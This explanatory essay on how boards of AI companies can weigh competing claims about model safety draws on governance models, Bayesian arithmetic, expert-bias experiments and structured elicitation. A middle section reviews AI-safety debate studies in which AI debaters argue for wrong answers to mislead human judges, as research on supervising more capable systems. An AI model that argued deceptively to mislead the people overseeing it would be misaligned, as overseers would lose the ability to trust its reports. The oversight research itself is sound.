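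### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) models a chief executive who knows more than the directors and chooses whether to share what he knows. The board both advises and monitors him. Sharing gets him better advice, but it also makes the board more likely to overrule him, and he values being in control.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a chief executive gains 3 from good advice and loses 10 if the board overrules him. With a friendly board, sharing his information raises the chance of being overruled from 10 to 30 percent. That adds 2 to his expected loss, less than the 3 he gains, so he shares. With a strict board, sharing raises the chance from 20 to 60 percent, which adds 4, so he keeps quiet. Shareholders may therefore be better off with the friendlier board. The model fits the boards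 described earlier, whose directors depend on management for most of what they know.

This implies that a safety committee with the power to stop a launch may hear less about worrying early results than one that can only give advice. Appointing friendlier members would help information reach the committee, but those members might be unwilling to act on it.

The later model described on CLS Blue Sky Blog adds a second remedy, giving the chief executive more shares. This makes him less inclined to expand the company at the shareholders' expense, so he has less to fear from an informed board. The model also predicts friendly boards at companies where the chief executive starts with a large information advantage, as he probably does at an AI company. But owning more shares aligns his interests with those of the shareholders, and much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people.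 The shares may even give him more to gain from an early launch.

It seems better to make the committee less dependent on what the chief executive chooses to share. The company could send test results to him and the committee at the same time, and the safety lead could report to both. His silence would then matter less. He might still influence which tests staff run, so the committee would also need some control over the testing plan.

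### How much to discount what each side says

Directors can apply the main idea in these models by treating a statement like a test result and using Bayes' rule, as for the 300 attempts. They multiply their earlier odds that the AI model is dangerous by how often the speaker would make the statement if the model were dangerous, divided by how often she would make it if the model were safe.

Suppose 2 percent of models like this one are seriously dangerous. A safety researcher warns the board about dangerous models 90 percent of the time and about safe ones 60 percent of the time. An executive reassures the board about safe models 95 percent of the time and about dangerous ones 80 percent of the time. The researcher's warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the chance from 2 percent to about 3 percent. The executive's reassurance then multiplies the odds by 0.8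 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84, which lowers the chance to about 2.5 percent, so hearing both sides has barely changed the directors' estimate.

If the executive warns them too, the factor is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, and the chance rises from 3 percent to about 11 percent. The reason may be easier to see with a count of 10,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous.

| What the board hears | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
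|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher warns, the executive reassures | 144 | 5,586 | 2.5% |
| Both warn | 36 | 294 | 11% |
| Both reassure | 16 | 3,724 | 0.4% |
| The researcher reassures, the executive warns | 4 | 196 | 2% |

Statements against the speaker's interest carry much more information than predictable ones, which carry little because the speaker would probably have made them anyway. This is also true of the researcher, whose reassurance alone would cut the chance of danger from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, a much larger change than her warning produces.

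The calculation assumes that the two statements are independent given whether the model is dangerous. This means that if the model is dangerous, the executive is equally likely to warn whether or not the researcher has warned, and the same is true if the model is safe. If he is only repeating her warning, and would repeat a false one as readily as a true one, his agreement adds no evidence and the chance stays at 3 percent. A director who hears both warn should therefore ask the executive what changed his mind.

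A board can also discount a warning without dismissing it. Under the stricter of the earlier cut-offs, a 1 percent chance of danger, the board should delay release unless both people reassure it. Under the looser one, about 9 percent, it should release the model after the usual dispute but delay if both people warn.

The percentages are the weak point, because a board has seldom seen enough launches to estimate them and almost never learns which models were dangerous. A wrong guess distorts the conclusion most when the statement is rare. If the executive warns about 1 percent of safe models instead of 5 percent, two warnings imply a 38 percent chance of danger instead of 11 percent. Job titles are also a poor guide to the rates. A safety researcher who fears for her job may warn only when she is very worried, and her warning then deserves far more weight than a factor of 1.5. Advisers can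 also learn how the board discounts their advice. An executive who has noticed that concessions make him more credible may concede a two-day delay this month so that the board will believe him about a much more dangerous model next month.

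## Experiments in which non-experts judge between competing experts

To discount a warning by the right amount, a director must know roughly how often each adviser exaggerates. Experimenters have tested listeners who know much less. They tell two people the answer to a question, let them contradict each other in front of a listener who doesn't know it, and count how often the listener ends up right. They can score the listener because they know the answer themselves, whereas nobody knows it when a board decides whether to release a model.

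### One expert paid to help and one paid to mislead

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, gave 324 students maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers. Students had 60 seconds, won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two students at random for each problem, showed them the right answer, and let each recommend either answer to the rest. One of these experts earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right, and the other earned the same for every listener who got it wrong. The listeners knew this but did not know which expert was which.

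In some groups, the experts also faced a penalty for lying or a check on their statements, or had to give reasons. The table shows the effects in percentage points, adjusted for problem difficulty and student ability. Blank answers count as incorrect.

| What the experts faced | Chance that an expert told the truth, compared with competition alone | Chance that a listener was right, compared with no advice |
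|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 (could be chance) |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 | +51 |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $15 penalty | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 (could be chance) | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| 50% chance of a check, $2 fine if caught | +35 | +40 |
| Certain check | +22 (could be chance) | +54 |
| Certain check, $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
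| Certain check, $2 fine | All told the truth | +60 |
| Exchange of reasons, free | −11 (could be chance) | +44 |
| Exchange of reasons, $1 each time | −5 (could be chance) | +43 |

Cheap-talk theory predicts that, under competition alone, listeners will ignore both experts because they cannot tell which expert is on their side. When the experts disagreed, listeners did no measurably better than students without advice. But hearing two true statements raised their chance of being right by 37 points. Listeners seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were telling the truth. That assumption was nearly always correct, and both experts lied about the same problem only twice. Two matching statements can be false only if the expert who wants the listeners to succeed also lies, which she has no reason to do.

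This was possible because the misleading experts sometimes told the truth when lying would have served them better. Misleading experts who had to exchange reasons never made that mistake, so their listeners never heard the experts agree. When a dispute reaches a board, the experts also disagree, at least about the main question. The directors may still find useful agreement if they break that question into smaller ones, such as whether the testers relied on ten familiar tricks.

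A $1 penalty made experts about as honest as a $15 one, even though the misleading expert could earn $5.50 by fooling all of the usual 11 listeners. The experimenters also tested checks, in which they silently replaced a false statement with the true one before the listeners heard it. Checking half the time did little by itself to make experts more honest. Adding a fine made them more honest and doubled the listeners' gain, from 23 points to 46.

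If a board has outsiders rescore a sample of the disputed answers, it should therefore decide in advance what happens to anyone who misreported them. It can enforce this only for claims that someone can prove false. The experimenters could fine every lie because they knew every answer, but a board cannot fine a chief executive for putting a risk at 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 100, because no one can prove the estimate false.

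The most encouraging result came from letting the experts exchange reasons, which helped listeners a great deal even though the experts disagreed every time. Each expert could give up to three reasons and reply to the other's. A student who can't solve a problem in a minute may still see which of two explanations contains the mistake. A director could spot the mistake in the same way when experts disagree about the arithmetic behind a risk estimate, but probably not when they disagree about a claim about growing viruses. A follow-up, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), found that competing testimony by itself did not bring unsophisticated listeners up to the level of sophisticated ones, or make people as good at hard problems as at easy ones.

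### Facts that only one side knows

Those experts knew the answer from the start, but in Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, 104 law students had to investigate a stabbing by buying facts about it, at a price that rose with each purchase. Half of them each represented one of the parties and earned more if their side won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair decision.

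When three quarters of the facts went against their client, partisans bought about 26 facts each and neutral investigators about 20. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups bought similar numbers. This partly supports Dewatripont and Tirole's case for paying advocates, since the partisans searched harder, but only when most of the facts were against their client. The partisans then passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while the neutral investigators passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. A board that hears only one partisan would get a very distorted sample, even if that partisan had searched hard.

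A judge's questioning sometimes brings out more of what two sides are hiding than their questioning of each other does. In an adversarial procedure the parties run the questioning, and in an inquisitorial one the judge does. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, drew on laboratory trials of both, including trials in which the decisive fact never came out. In the trials that Block ran with several colleagues, the adversarial procedure revealed more when the other side had some knowledge of the hidden facts, and the inquisitorial procedure revealed more when only one side knew them.

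This makes sense, because an opponent with a hint knows what to ask about. If the safety lead has heard that engineers abandoned a test halfway through, she can challenge the chief executive about it. If she hasn't, the test may never come up in an adversarial briefing, and the directors have to ask for that information themselves.

Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that cross-examination does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in a study's methods. Opposing experts do point out such flaws, but jurors appear to respond by trusting expert evidence less, whether the study is good or bad. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* is a little more positive and says that cross-examination and opposing experts both help sometimes. A director who hears two experts argue and concludes that nobody knows may be making the same mistake as the jurors,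 and in practice that conclusion favours whatever the company already planned to do.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Most of the newer experiments come from AI safety research. Researchers want to know how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. One proposal, called debate, is to have two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one informed adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

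Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, first tried this with people in every role. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. They argued over a two-answer question about the story, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving.

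Khan, Hughes and colleagues did find a difference with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the same kind of stories and a newer model, and they generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. Human judges answered correctly 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no help.

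Both studies relied on quotations that the judge could trust. In a version with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and that quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments. They point out that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. For the company, the test log takes the place of the story that the debaters quoted. If both sides can quote from the original transcripts and a third party confirms the quotations, the dispute over the three answers resembles these experiments. The dispute over the probability of an attack differs from them because there is no text to quote.

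In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. In the study by Michael and colleagues, a third of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer their latest reasoning. A director who changes sides during a meeting should probably say why and hear both experts reply before voting.

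### Newer tests with human judges

Directors often arrive with views about AI risk, whereas few people have prior opinions about an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people disagree strongly. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge factual claims about the disease after a debate or a consultancy with an AI model that cited scientific sources.

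Judges' accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 percent with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. The adviser did the most harm when the judge had started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge gave up the right answer in about half of those sessions. Debate was clearly better for judges with mainstream views, who were 71 percent accurate with debate and 56 percent with consultancy. For sceptical judges, the figures were 69 and 64 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

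Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without a source text, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), after short arguments by an AI model much stronger than those in the earlier studies. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after a debate but stayed at about 50 percent after consultancy.

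About half of the 16-point rise could have come without anyone learning anything, because a group that starts at 41 percent would get to 50 percent by guessing at random. The final score of 58 percent is a safer guide than the rise, and it is not much better than chance.

| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge could rely on | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
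| Khan and colleagues | AI | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | Citations to scientific sources | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | Arguments only | 58% | 49% |

Debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 points in every row, but both were much less accurate in the two experiments without verified quotations. The questions and judges also differed, so this doesn't prove that the lack of quotations was the cause, though it fits what Khan and colleagues found when they removed the quotations. A board should expect an adversarial briefing to be better than hearing the chief executive alone, but much less than 84 percent accurate on questions where it can't check what it hears.

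The judges' confidence was some indication of their accuracy. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges who were at least 75 percent confident were right 94 percent of the time. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who were that confident were right 74 percent of the time, so confidence was a much weaker sign of accuracy without a text. The COVID-19 judges were also overconfident, mostly when they were more than 80 percent sure.

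Carro and colleagues are also the only ones of the four to study groups of human judges, which makes their experiment especially relevant to a board. When they combined the answers that people gave separately after reading a debate, majority voting was 62.5 percent accurate and voting weighted by confidence was 65 percent accurate. Other groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes before answering again. Their accuracy was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after. Directors could therefore write down their views after hearing both sides and before talking to one another. This would not make them less accurate, and it would give them a record of what each director thought before the most senior person spoke.

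### Advisers who are usually right

Consultancy makes a single adviser look worse than most real advisers, because the adviser is wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic arrangement. Their 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language with help from an AI model that was right three times out of four, and they knew it was usually right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

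Participants scored 71 percent, below the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Reading both sets of arguments did not clearly improve scores overall. But people who had read them did better on the questions the model got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. In a second experiment, participants searched the internet to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

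A chief executive who says that a model is safe may also be right most of the time, because most models are safe. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, that the chief executive wants to release all 100, and that a delay always exposes the danger. A board that agrees every time is right in 95 cases and releases all five dangerous models. A board that follows the winner of a debate, and picks the right side 84 percent of the time, is right in only 84 cases, but on average it releases only 0.8 dangerous models and needlessly delays about 15 safe ones. The next table expresses the harm from each board's mistakes as a number of needless delays, using the two earlier assumptions about how bad a dangerous release is.

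| What the board does | Dangerous release 10 times as bad as a needless delay | 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always releases | 50 | 500 |
| Always delays | 95 | 95 |
| Follows a debate, 84% accuracy | 23 | 95 |
| Follows a debate, 58% accuracy | 61 | 250 |

At 84 percent accuracy, debate is easily the best choice in the first column and ties with constant delay in the second. At 58 percent, one of the fixed policies beats it in both. A board does not have to follow the winner of a debate, and it should combine what it hears with what it already knew about such models. But these numbers show that a verdict is worth little when the directors can barely tell which side is right, and that a low overall score can still be acceptable if it comes with far fewer dangerous releases.

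The experiments differ from a real dispute in two more ways. In the story experiments, one debater knew that the passage contradicted him and had to hide this from the judge. A chief executive who sincerely believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 has nothing to hide, so directors who watch for evasion may find none even if he is wrong by a factor of 100. He and the safety lead may also both be wrong, whereas in the experiments one side always had the right answer.

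The other is that nobody's career depended on the verdict. The debaters took whichever side the experimenters assigned and were free to argue as hard as they could. In the debates that Khan and colleagues studied, judges most often erred because the side with the right answer argued it weakly. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 percent of the wrong verdicts. A safety lead who softens her case against the chief executive because he decides on her promotion would produce the same error, and the directors would see only that his argument was better.

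## Measured effects of incentives on experts, and how well listeners correct for them

Incentives can lead experts to misstate their views knowingly, as when a safety lead softens her case to protect her promotion, but they can also affect people who don't notice them. In motivated reasoning, someone who wants a conclusion to be true accepts the evidence for it too easily, looks harder for flaws in the evidence against it, and ends up sincerely believing it. A chief executive who says the risk is 1 in 10,000 may be lying and think it is 1 in 100, or he may have talked himself into believing the lower figure because it is convenient.

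Directors need to distinguish experts who lie from experts who are sincerely mistaken, because many safeguards work only against liars. A fine for false statements made the experts in Boudreau and McCubbins' experiments much more honest, but it cannot deter someone who believes what he says.

### Two readings of one case file

In experiments in the 1990s, pairs of students played the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. Both read the same 27 pages about the accident. Before negotiating, each guessed what a real judge had awarded, and a good guess earned money or course credit, so they had a reason to be objective. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that students who played the motorcyclist still guessed almost twice as much, on average, as those who played the driver.

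The bias disappeared when students read the file first and learned their role just before negotiating. The idea behind this test is that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, lecture notes).

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the comparison and found that people who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original study. One of its statistical analyses favoured no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner considered the replication a success overall. The bias does not seem limited to students, since *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports it in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards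 in Pennsylvania.

The safety lead and the chief executive know their roles before they see any test results, but they can agree before testing begins on which results would justify a delay. An outside reviewer can also read the file before learning what each of them wants.

Telling the students about the bias did not help, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. These figures are rough because there were only 49 pairs, and two people can also converge on a wrong number. The students kept their lists private. If directors ask to read the lists, each adviser has a reason to include only harmless weaknesses, so it may be better to have both advisers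 write their lists privately and then give their estimates again.

### Experts who thought one side had hired them

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the files of sex offenders, supposedly for a real legal review. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and said he worked for the prosecution or the defence, whichever side the researchers had assigned to that expert. All the experts then scored the same offenders.

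One of their tools was a 40-point psychopathy checklist, on which a score of 30 or more usually counts as dangerous. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in ordinary research, two experts using the checklist score the same person within two points of each other 92 percent of the time. In the experiment, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of the pairings. Ordinary error would produce a gap that large in less than 3 percent.

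The researchers assigned the sides, so the difference can't come from lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them, as lawyers can in real cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that patterns in court records cannot show why experts favour the side that hired them. A chief executive who chooses the outside reviewer can therefore bias the review both by picking someone sympathetic and by briefing them.

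Some experts in the experiment did not show the bias, and those who did may not have known it. When the researchers sent participants their scores, older experts thought younger ones were most likely to be biased, while newcomers suspected bias in experienced experts. Forensic evaluators also tend to believe they can correct their own bias through willpower and introspection, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*.

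More structured methods have not solved the problem either. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a witness statement was credible, and told each one that the defence, the prosecuting side or the court had hired them. Half had to use a grid to compare each piece of evidence with each possible explanation. The final ratings did not differ measurably between the groups. However, participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the witness more than those working for the prosecuting side did, and using the grid did not change this. Directors should therefore look at what a report emphasises and leaves out, even if its conclusion seems moderate.

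### Drug trials and who paid for them

AI companies, like drug companies, test their own products and pay for much of the outside testing. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by funding. Studies paid for by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27 percent more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. In the few papers that checked, industry-funded studies were also less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their results.

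*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of exactly the same psychiatric drugs, to rule out the possibility that companies get better results because they pay for trials of better drugs. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Much of the difference seems to come from which trials get published, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may prevent it. This is a good reason for a board to request the full list of tests, especially if staff add each test to the list before they run it.

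Lundh and colleagues could not explain the bias with the standard checklist for flaws in a study's design, which is the most worrying finding for a non-expert director. Sponsored trials could be biased without looking badly run. A director who finds nothing wrong with how a safety test was run has learned something, but the company may have had several tests to choose from, and this one may be the most flattering.

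### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Companies usually deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by having advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. The advisers had seen the jar up close, and some earned more when the guesses were high. Listeners did not discount these advisers' advice enough, even after learning about the conflict, and advisers who had disclosed it exaggerated more. If disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 and the listener to subtract only another $2, the listener's guess ends up further from the true value than it would have been without disclosure.

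*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines two likely reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel entitled to exaggerate more, and one who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. A chief executive who opens with "you all know I want to launch" could exaggerate for either reason.

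Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but could feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would openly deny the adviser something he wanted. The pressure fell when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A board can arrange this by having the company secretary report each adviser's interests and by voting after both advisers have left the room.

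Later experiments have produced mixed results on whether disclosure helps. Some found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a reputation to protect and found that compulsory disclosure could still make things worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A listener who knows that can ignore the advice. When an adviser is sincere, the listener has to guess how far the conflict has shifted an honest opinion, which even the adviser doesn't know.

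A declaration of interests is useful mainly if it leads the board to act, for example by not letting the person who declared the interest choose the reviewer. Removing the conflict would be better. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) mentions that regulators separated auditing from consulting at accounting firms, which goes further than telling clients that the same firm sells both.

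### Looking an executive in the eye

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, which matters because directors sometimes say they trust an executive because they have met him and asked him directly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which a total of 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the truths but only about 47 percent of the lies.

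Suppose a director starts out 90 percent sure that a chief executive is telling the truth, and that she is as good at detecting lies as the people in these studies. After meeting him, she should be about 91 percent sure if he seemed honest and about 88 percent sure if he seemed dishonest. She has learned almost nothing about his honesty from the meeting, though she may leave it feeling much more certain.

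Police officers, judges, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies were no more accurate than other people at telling lies from truth when both groups judged the same statements. People who only read a transcript did about as well as those who could both see and hear the speaker, and better than those who watched a silent video. People also judged speakers more truthful when talking with them than when watching them talk to someone else, but were not measurably better at spotting their lies.

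Demeanour may even make an honest expert look dishonest. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a later set of meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. A researcher who stumbles through her first board presentation may seem less truthful than a chief executive who presents every month.

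Unlike in a boardroom, the typical statement in these studies lasted less than a minute, the speakers were strangers, and many had little at stake. They were also about equally likely to lie or tell the truth, which is an artificial mix. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines its effects. A director who has known an executive for ten years might do better, but in direct comparisons, some earlier exposure to a speaker raised accuracy only from 52 to 56 percent. Candor is the habit of telling the board everything it needs to know, and an executive can fail at it without saying anything false, for example by leaving out an abandoned test. Checking what he said against documents is therefore a better way to judge it.

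Even a perfect lie detector would miss motivated reasoning, since both advisers may sincerely believe their estimates.

### What each side at an AI company stands to gain

It is easy to assume that executives want to launch and safety researchers want to delay. Their incentives are more mixed than that.

| Incentive | Chief executive | Safety lead | Can the board measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Gains if a launch raises the company's value | Often gains too, usually from far fewer shares | Yes, from company records |
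| Bonus | May depend on revenue or a launch date | May depend on the same targets, or on safety work | Yes, from contracts |
| Competition | May lose customers and staff if a rival launches first | May fear that too, or fear that a launch will make rivals hurry | Hardly |
| Career | Investors reward growth, and may blame him for a delay or a disaster | Her boss may punish a warning, while other researchers may admire it | Partly |
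| Funding | A successful launch helps to pay for the next model | Evidence of danger can justify a larger team | Partly, from budgets |
| Identity and loyalty | May have promised that the company can move fast safely | May have spent years warning about AI, among friends who agree | No |

Owning shares gives both people a financial reason to favour a launch. This incentive may be stronger at a listed company, because investors can react to a delay on the day they hear of it and staff can see how much money it cost them. Other employees may also hold shares, as OpenAI's did during the dispute of November 2023. An engineer who supports the chief executive's view may therefore have the same financial interest in a launch.

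A safety lead who owns shares in her company and asks for a delay is arguing against her financial interest, which makes her somewhat more credible. The delay may still benefit her reputation and her team. Some safety researchers belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI risk as a major cause. Members could find it awkward to conclude that a danger is small. But people already worried about AI are more likely to join such a movement and to choose safety work, so their agreement doesn't show that loyalty produced their views.

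Executives have convenient beliefs that are equally hard to test. One is that a delay would achieve nothing because a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway. This may be true, but an executive who wants to launch would like to believe it either way.

A board can compare experts' financial stakes in dollars or as a share of their wealth. Suppose a three-month delay would lower the company's value by 1 percent. A chief executive with $400 million in shares would lose $4 million, and a safety lead with $4 million in shares would lose $40,000. The chief executive's loss is 100 times larger in dollars, but if the shares are all they own, each loses 1 percent of their wealth. It isn't clear which comparison better predicts how far their judgment will shift. The forensic experts' judgments shifted after a short talk with a lawyer and a fee of up to $400, which was the same for both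 sides. A small payment may therefore come with a large bias if the person feels part of a team.

Money, friendship and professional pride have no common unit, so a board has no good basis for assuming that the two sides' incentives cancel out, or for saying exactly how much larger one is. The chief executive probably has the larger financial incentive. He also has more power over what the board sees, so an equal bias on his part would do more damage.

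A company can measure some of its staff's bias instead of guessing it from their incentives. It could mix transcripts from its own model with transcripts from a competitor's and have the same staff score them with and without the companies' names. If they score their own company's transcripts as safer when they know whose they are, the difference estimates their bias. This method works for scoring answers about a virus, but it has no equivalent for a forecast that nobody can score, such as the chance of an attack within a year.

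### Why a motive doesn't show that a claim is false

A person with an interest in a dispute can still be right about it. In the invented dispute, the chief executive says that the safeguards are adequate, and the safety lead says that they are not. Both have motives, but one of them must be right, so a director who rejected both claims because of those motives would reach a contradiction.

A predictable statement is weak evidence, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so a director who hears one should stay close to her earlier belief. She should not move towards the opposite view, just as a drug doesn't stop working because its manufacturer paid for the trial. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, but so did 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Mixed funding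 still includes the sponsor's money, and highly cited trials may be unusually successful, so the true effect of funding could be larger or smaller than this 12-point gap. But a reader who assumed every sponsored result was false would have been wrong very often.

A motive is also irrelevant to evidence that someone else can inspect. Once an independent biologist has confirmed that all 300 attempts failed, the chief executive's bonus is no longer a reason to doubt that result, though it may still be a reason to question whether 300 attempts were enough.

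Directors can use experts' motives to decide which claims to check when the budget is limited. The experts in the study by Murrie and colleagues differed less on a second, more standardised tool than on the psychopathy checklist, which suggests that bias grows with the amount of judgment required. Counting failed attempts requires little judgment, deciding whether an answer contains a usable step requires more, and estimating how many people would attempt an attack requires the most. If the board can afford only one outside review, it should probably choose a claim that its author gains from, that depends heavily on judgment, and that would change the decision if it were wrong.

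## Methods for eliciting and combining expert judgments of risk

An AI company estimating how many people would attempt an attack has too few past cases to base the estimate on. People who plan for volcanic eruptions or melting ice sheets have the same problem, and they often use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' numerical judgments.

### Turning a dispute into questions with answers

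The organisers first replace the question "Is this model dangerous?" with quantities that have a true value, even if nobody knows it yet. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. In the dispute over the virus, a similar split might show that the safety lead and the chief executive agree about the safeguards, but that their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 because she expects 5,000 people to try and he expects 50.

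The organisers then give every expert the same evidence and ask for estimates in private, usually a range as well as a best guess, because the range shows how sure the expert is. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), an independent facilitator collected each expert's lowest, highest and best estimates in confidence and presented them without names. Confidentiality matters even more in a company, where one expert may decide on another's promotion.

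### Cooke's classical model

The simplest way to combine the estimates is to average them, which gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In 1991 Roger Cooke published an alternative, the classical model, which gives more influence to experts who do better on a test. The test is made up of seed questions, whose answers only the organisers know. In the Brexit study these were about past changes in food prices. An AI company could ask experts who had not seen the results how many of 1,000 attacks got through an older model's safeguards.

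For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50 percent chance that it is below the second and a 95 percent chance that it is below the third. If she is well calibrated, about 1 in 20 true answers will fall below her lowest number, 9 between the lowest and the middle, 9 between the middle and the highest, and 1 above the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the model scores her. It first measures how far her results are from that pattern:

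T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and p is the share expected for a perfectly calibrated expert (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

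An expert could score well on calibration by always giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones:

Information = Σ p ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the plausible scale that each interval covers. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In the next table, a virologist and a machine-learning researcher have each answered 20 seed questions.

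| | Virologist | Machine-learning researcher |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals (1, 9, 9 and 1 expected) | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| T | 0.22 | 12.4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Share of the scale between lowest and highest number | 40% | 10% |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.54 | 0.011 |
| Weight | 98% | 2% |

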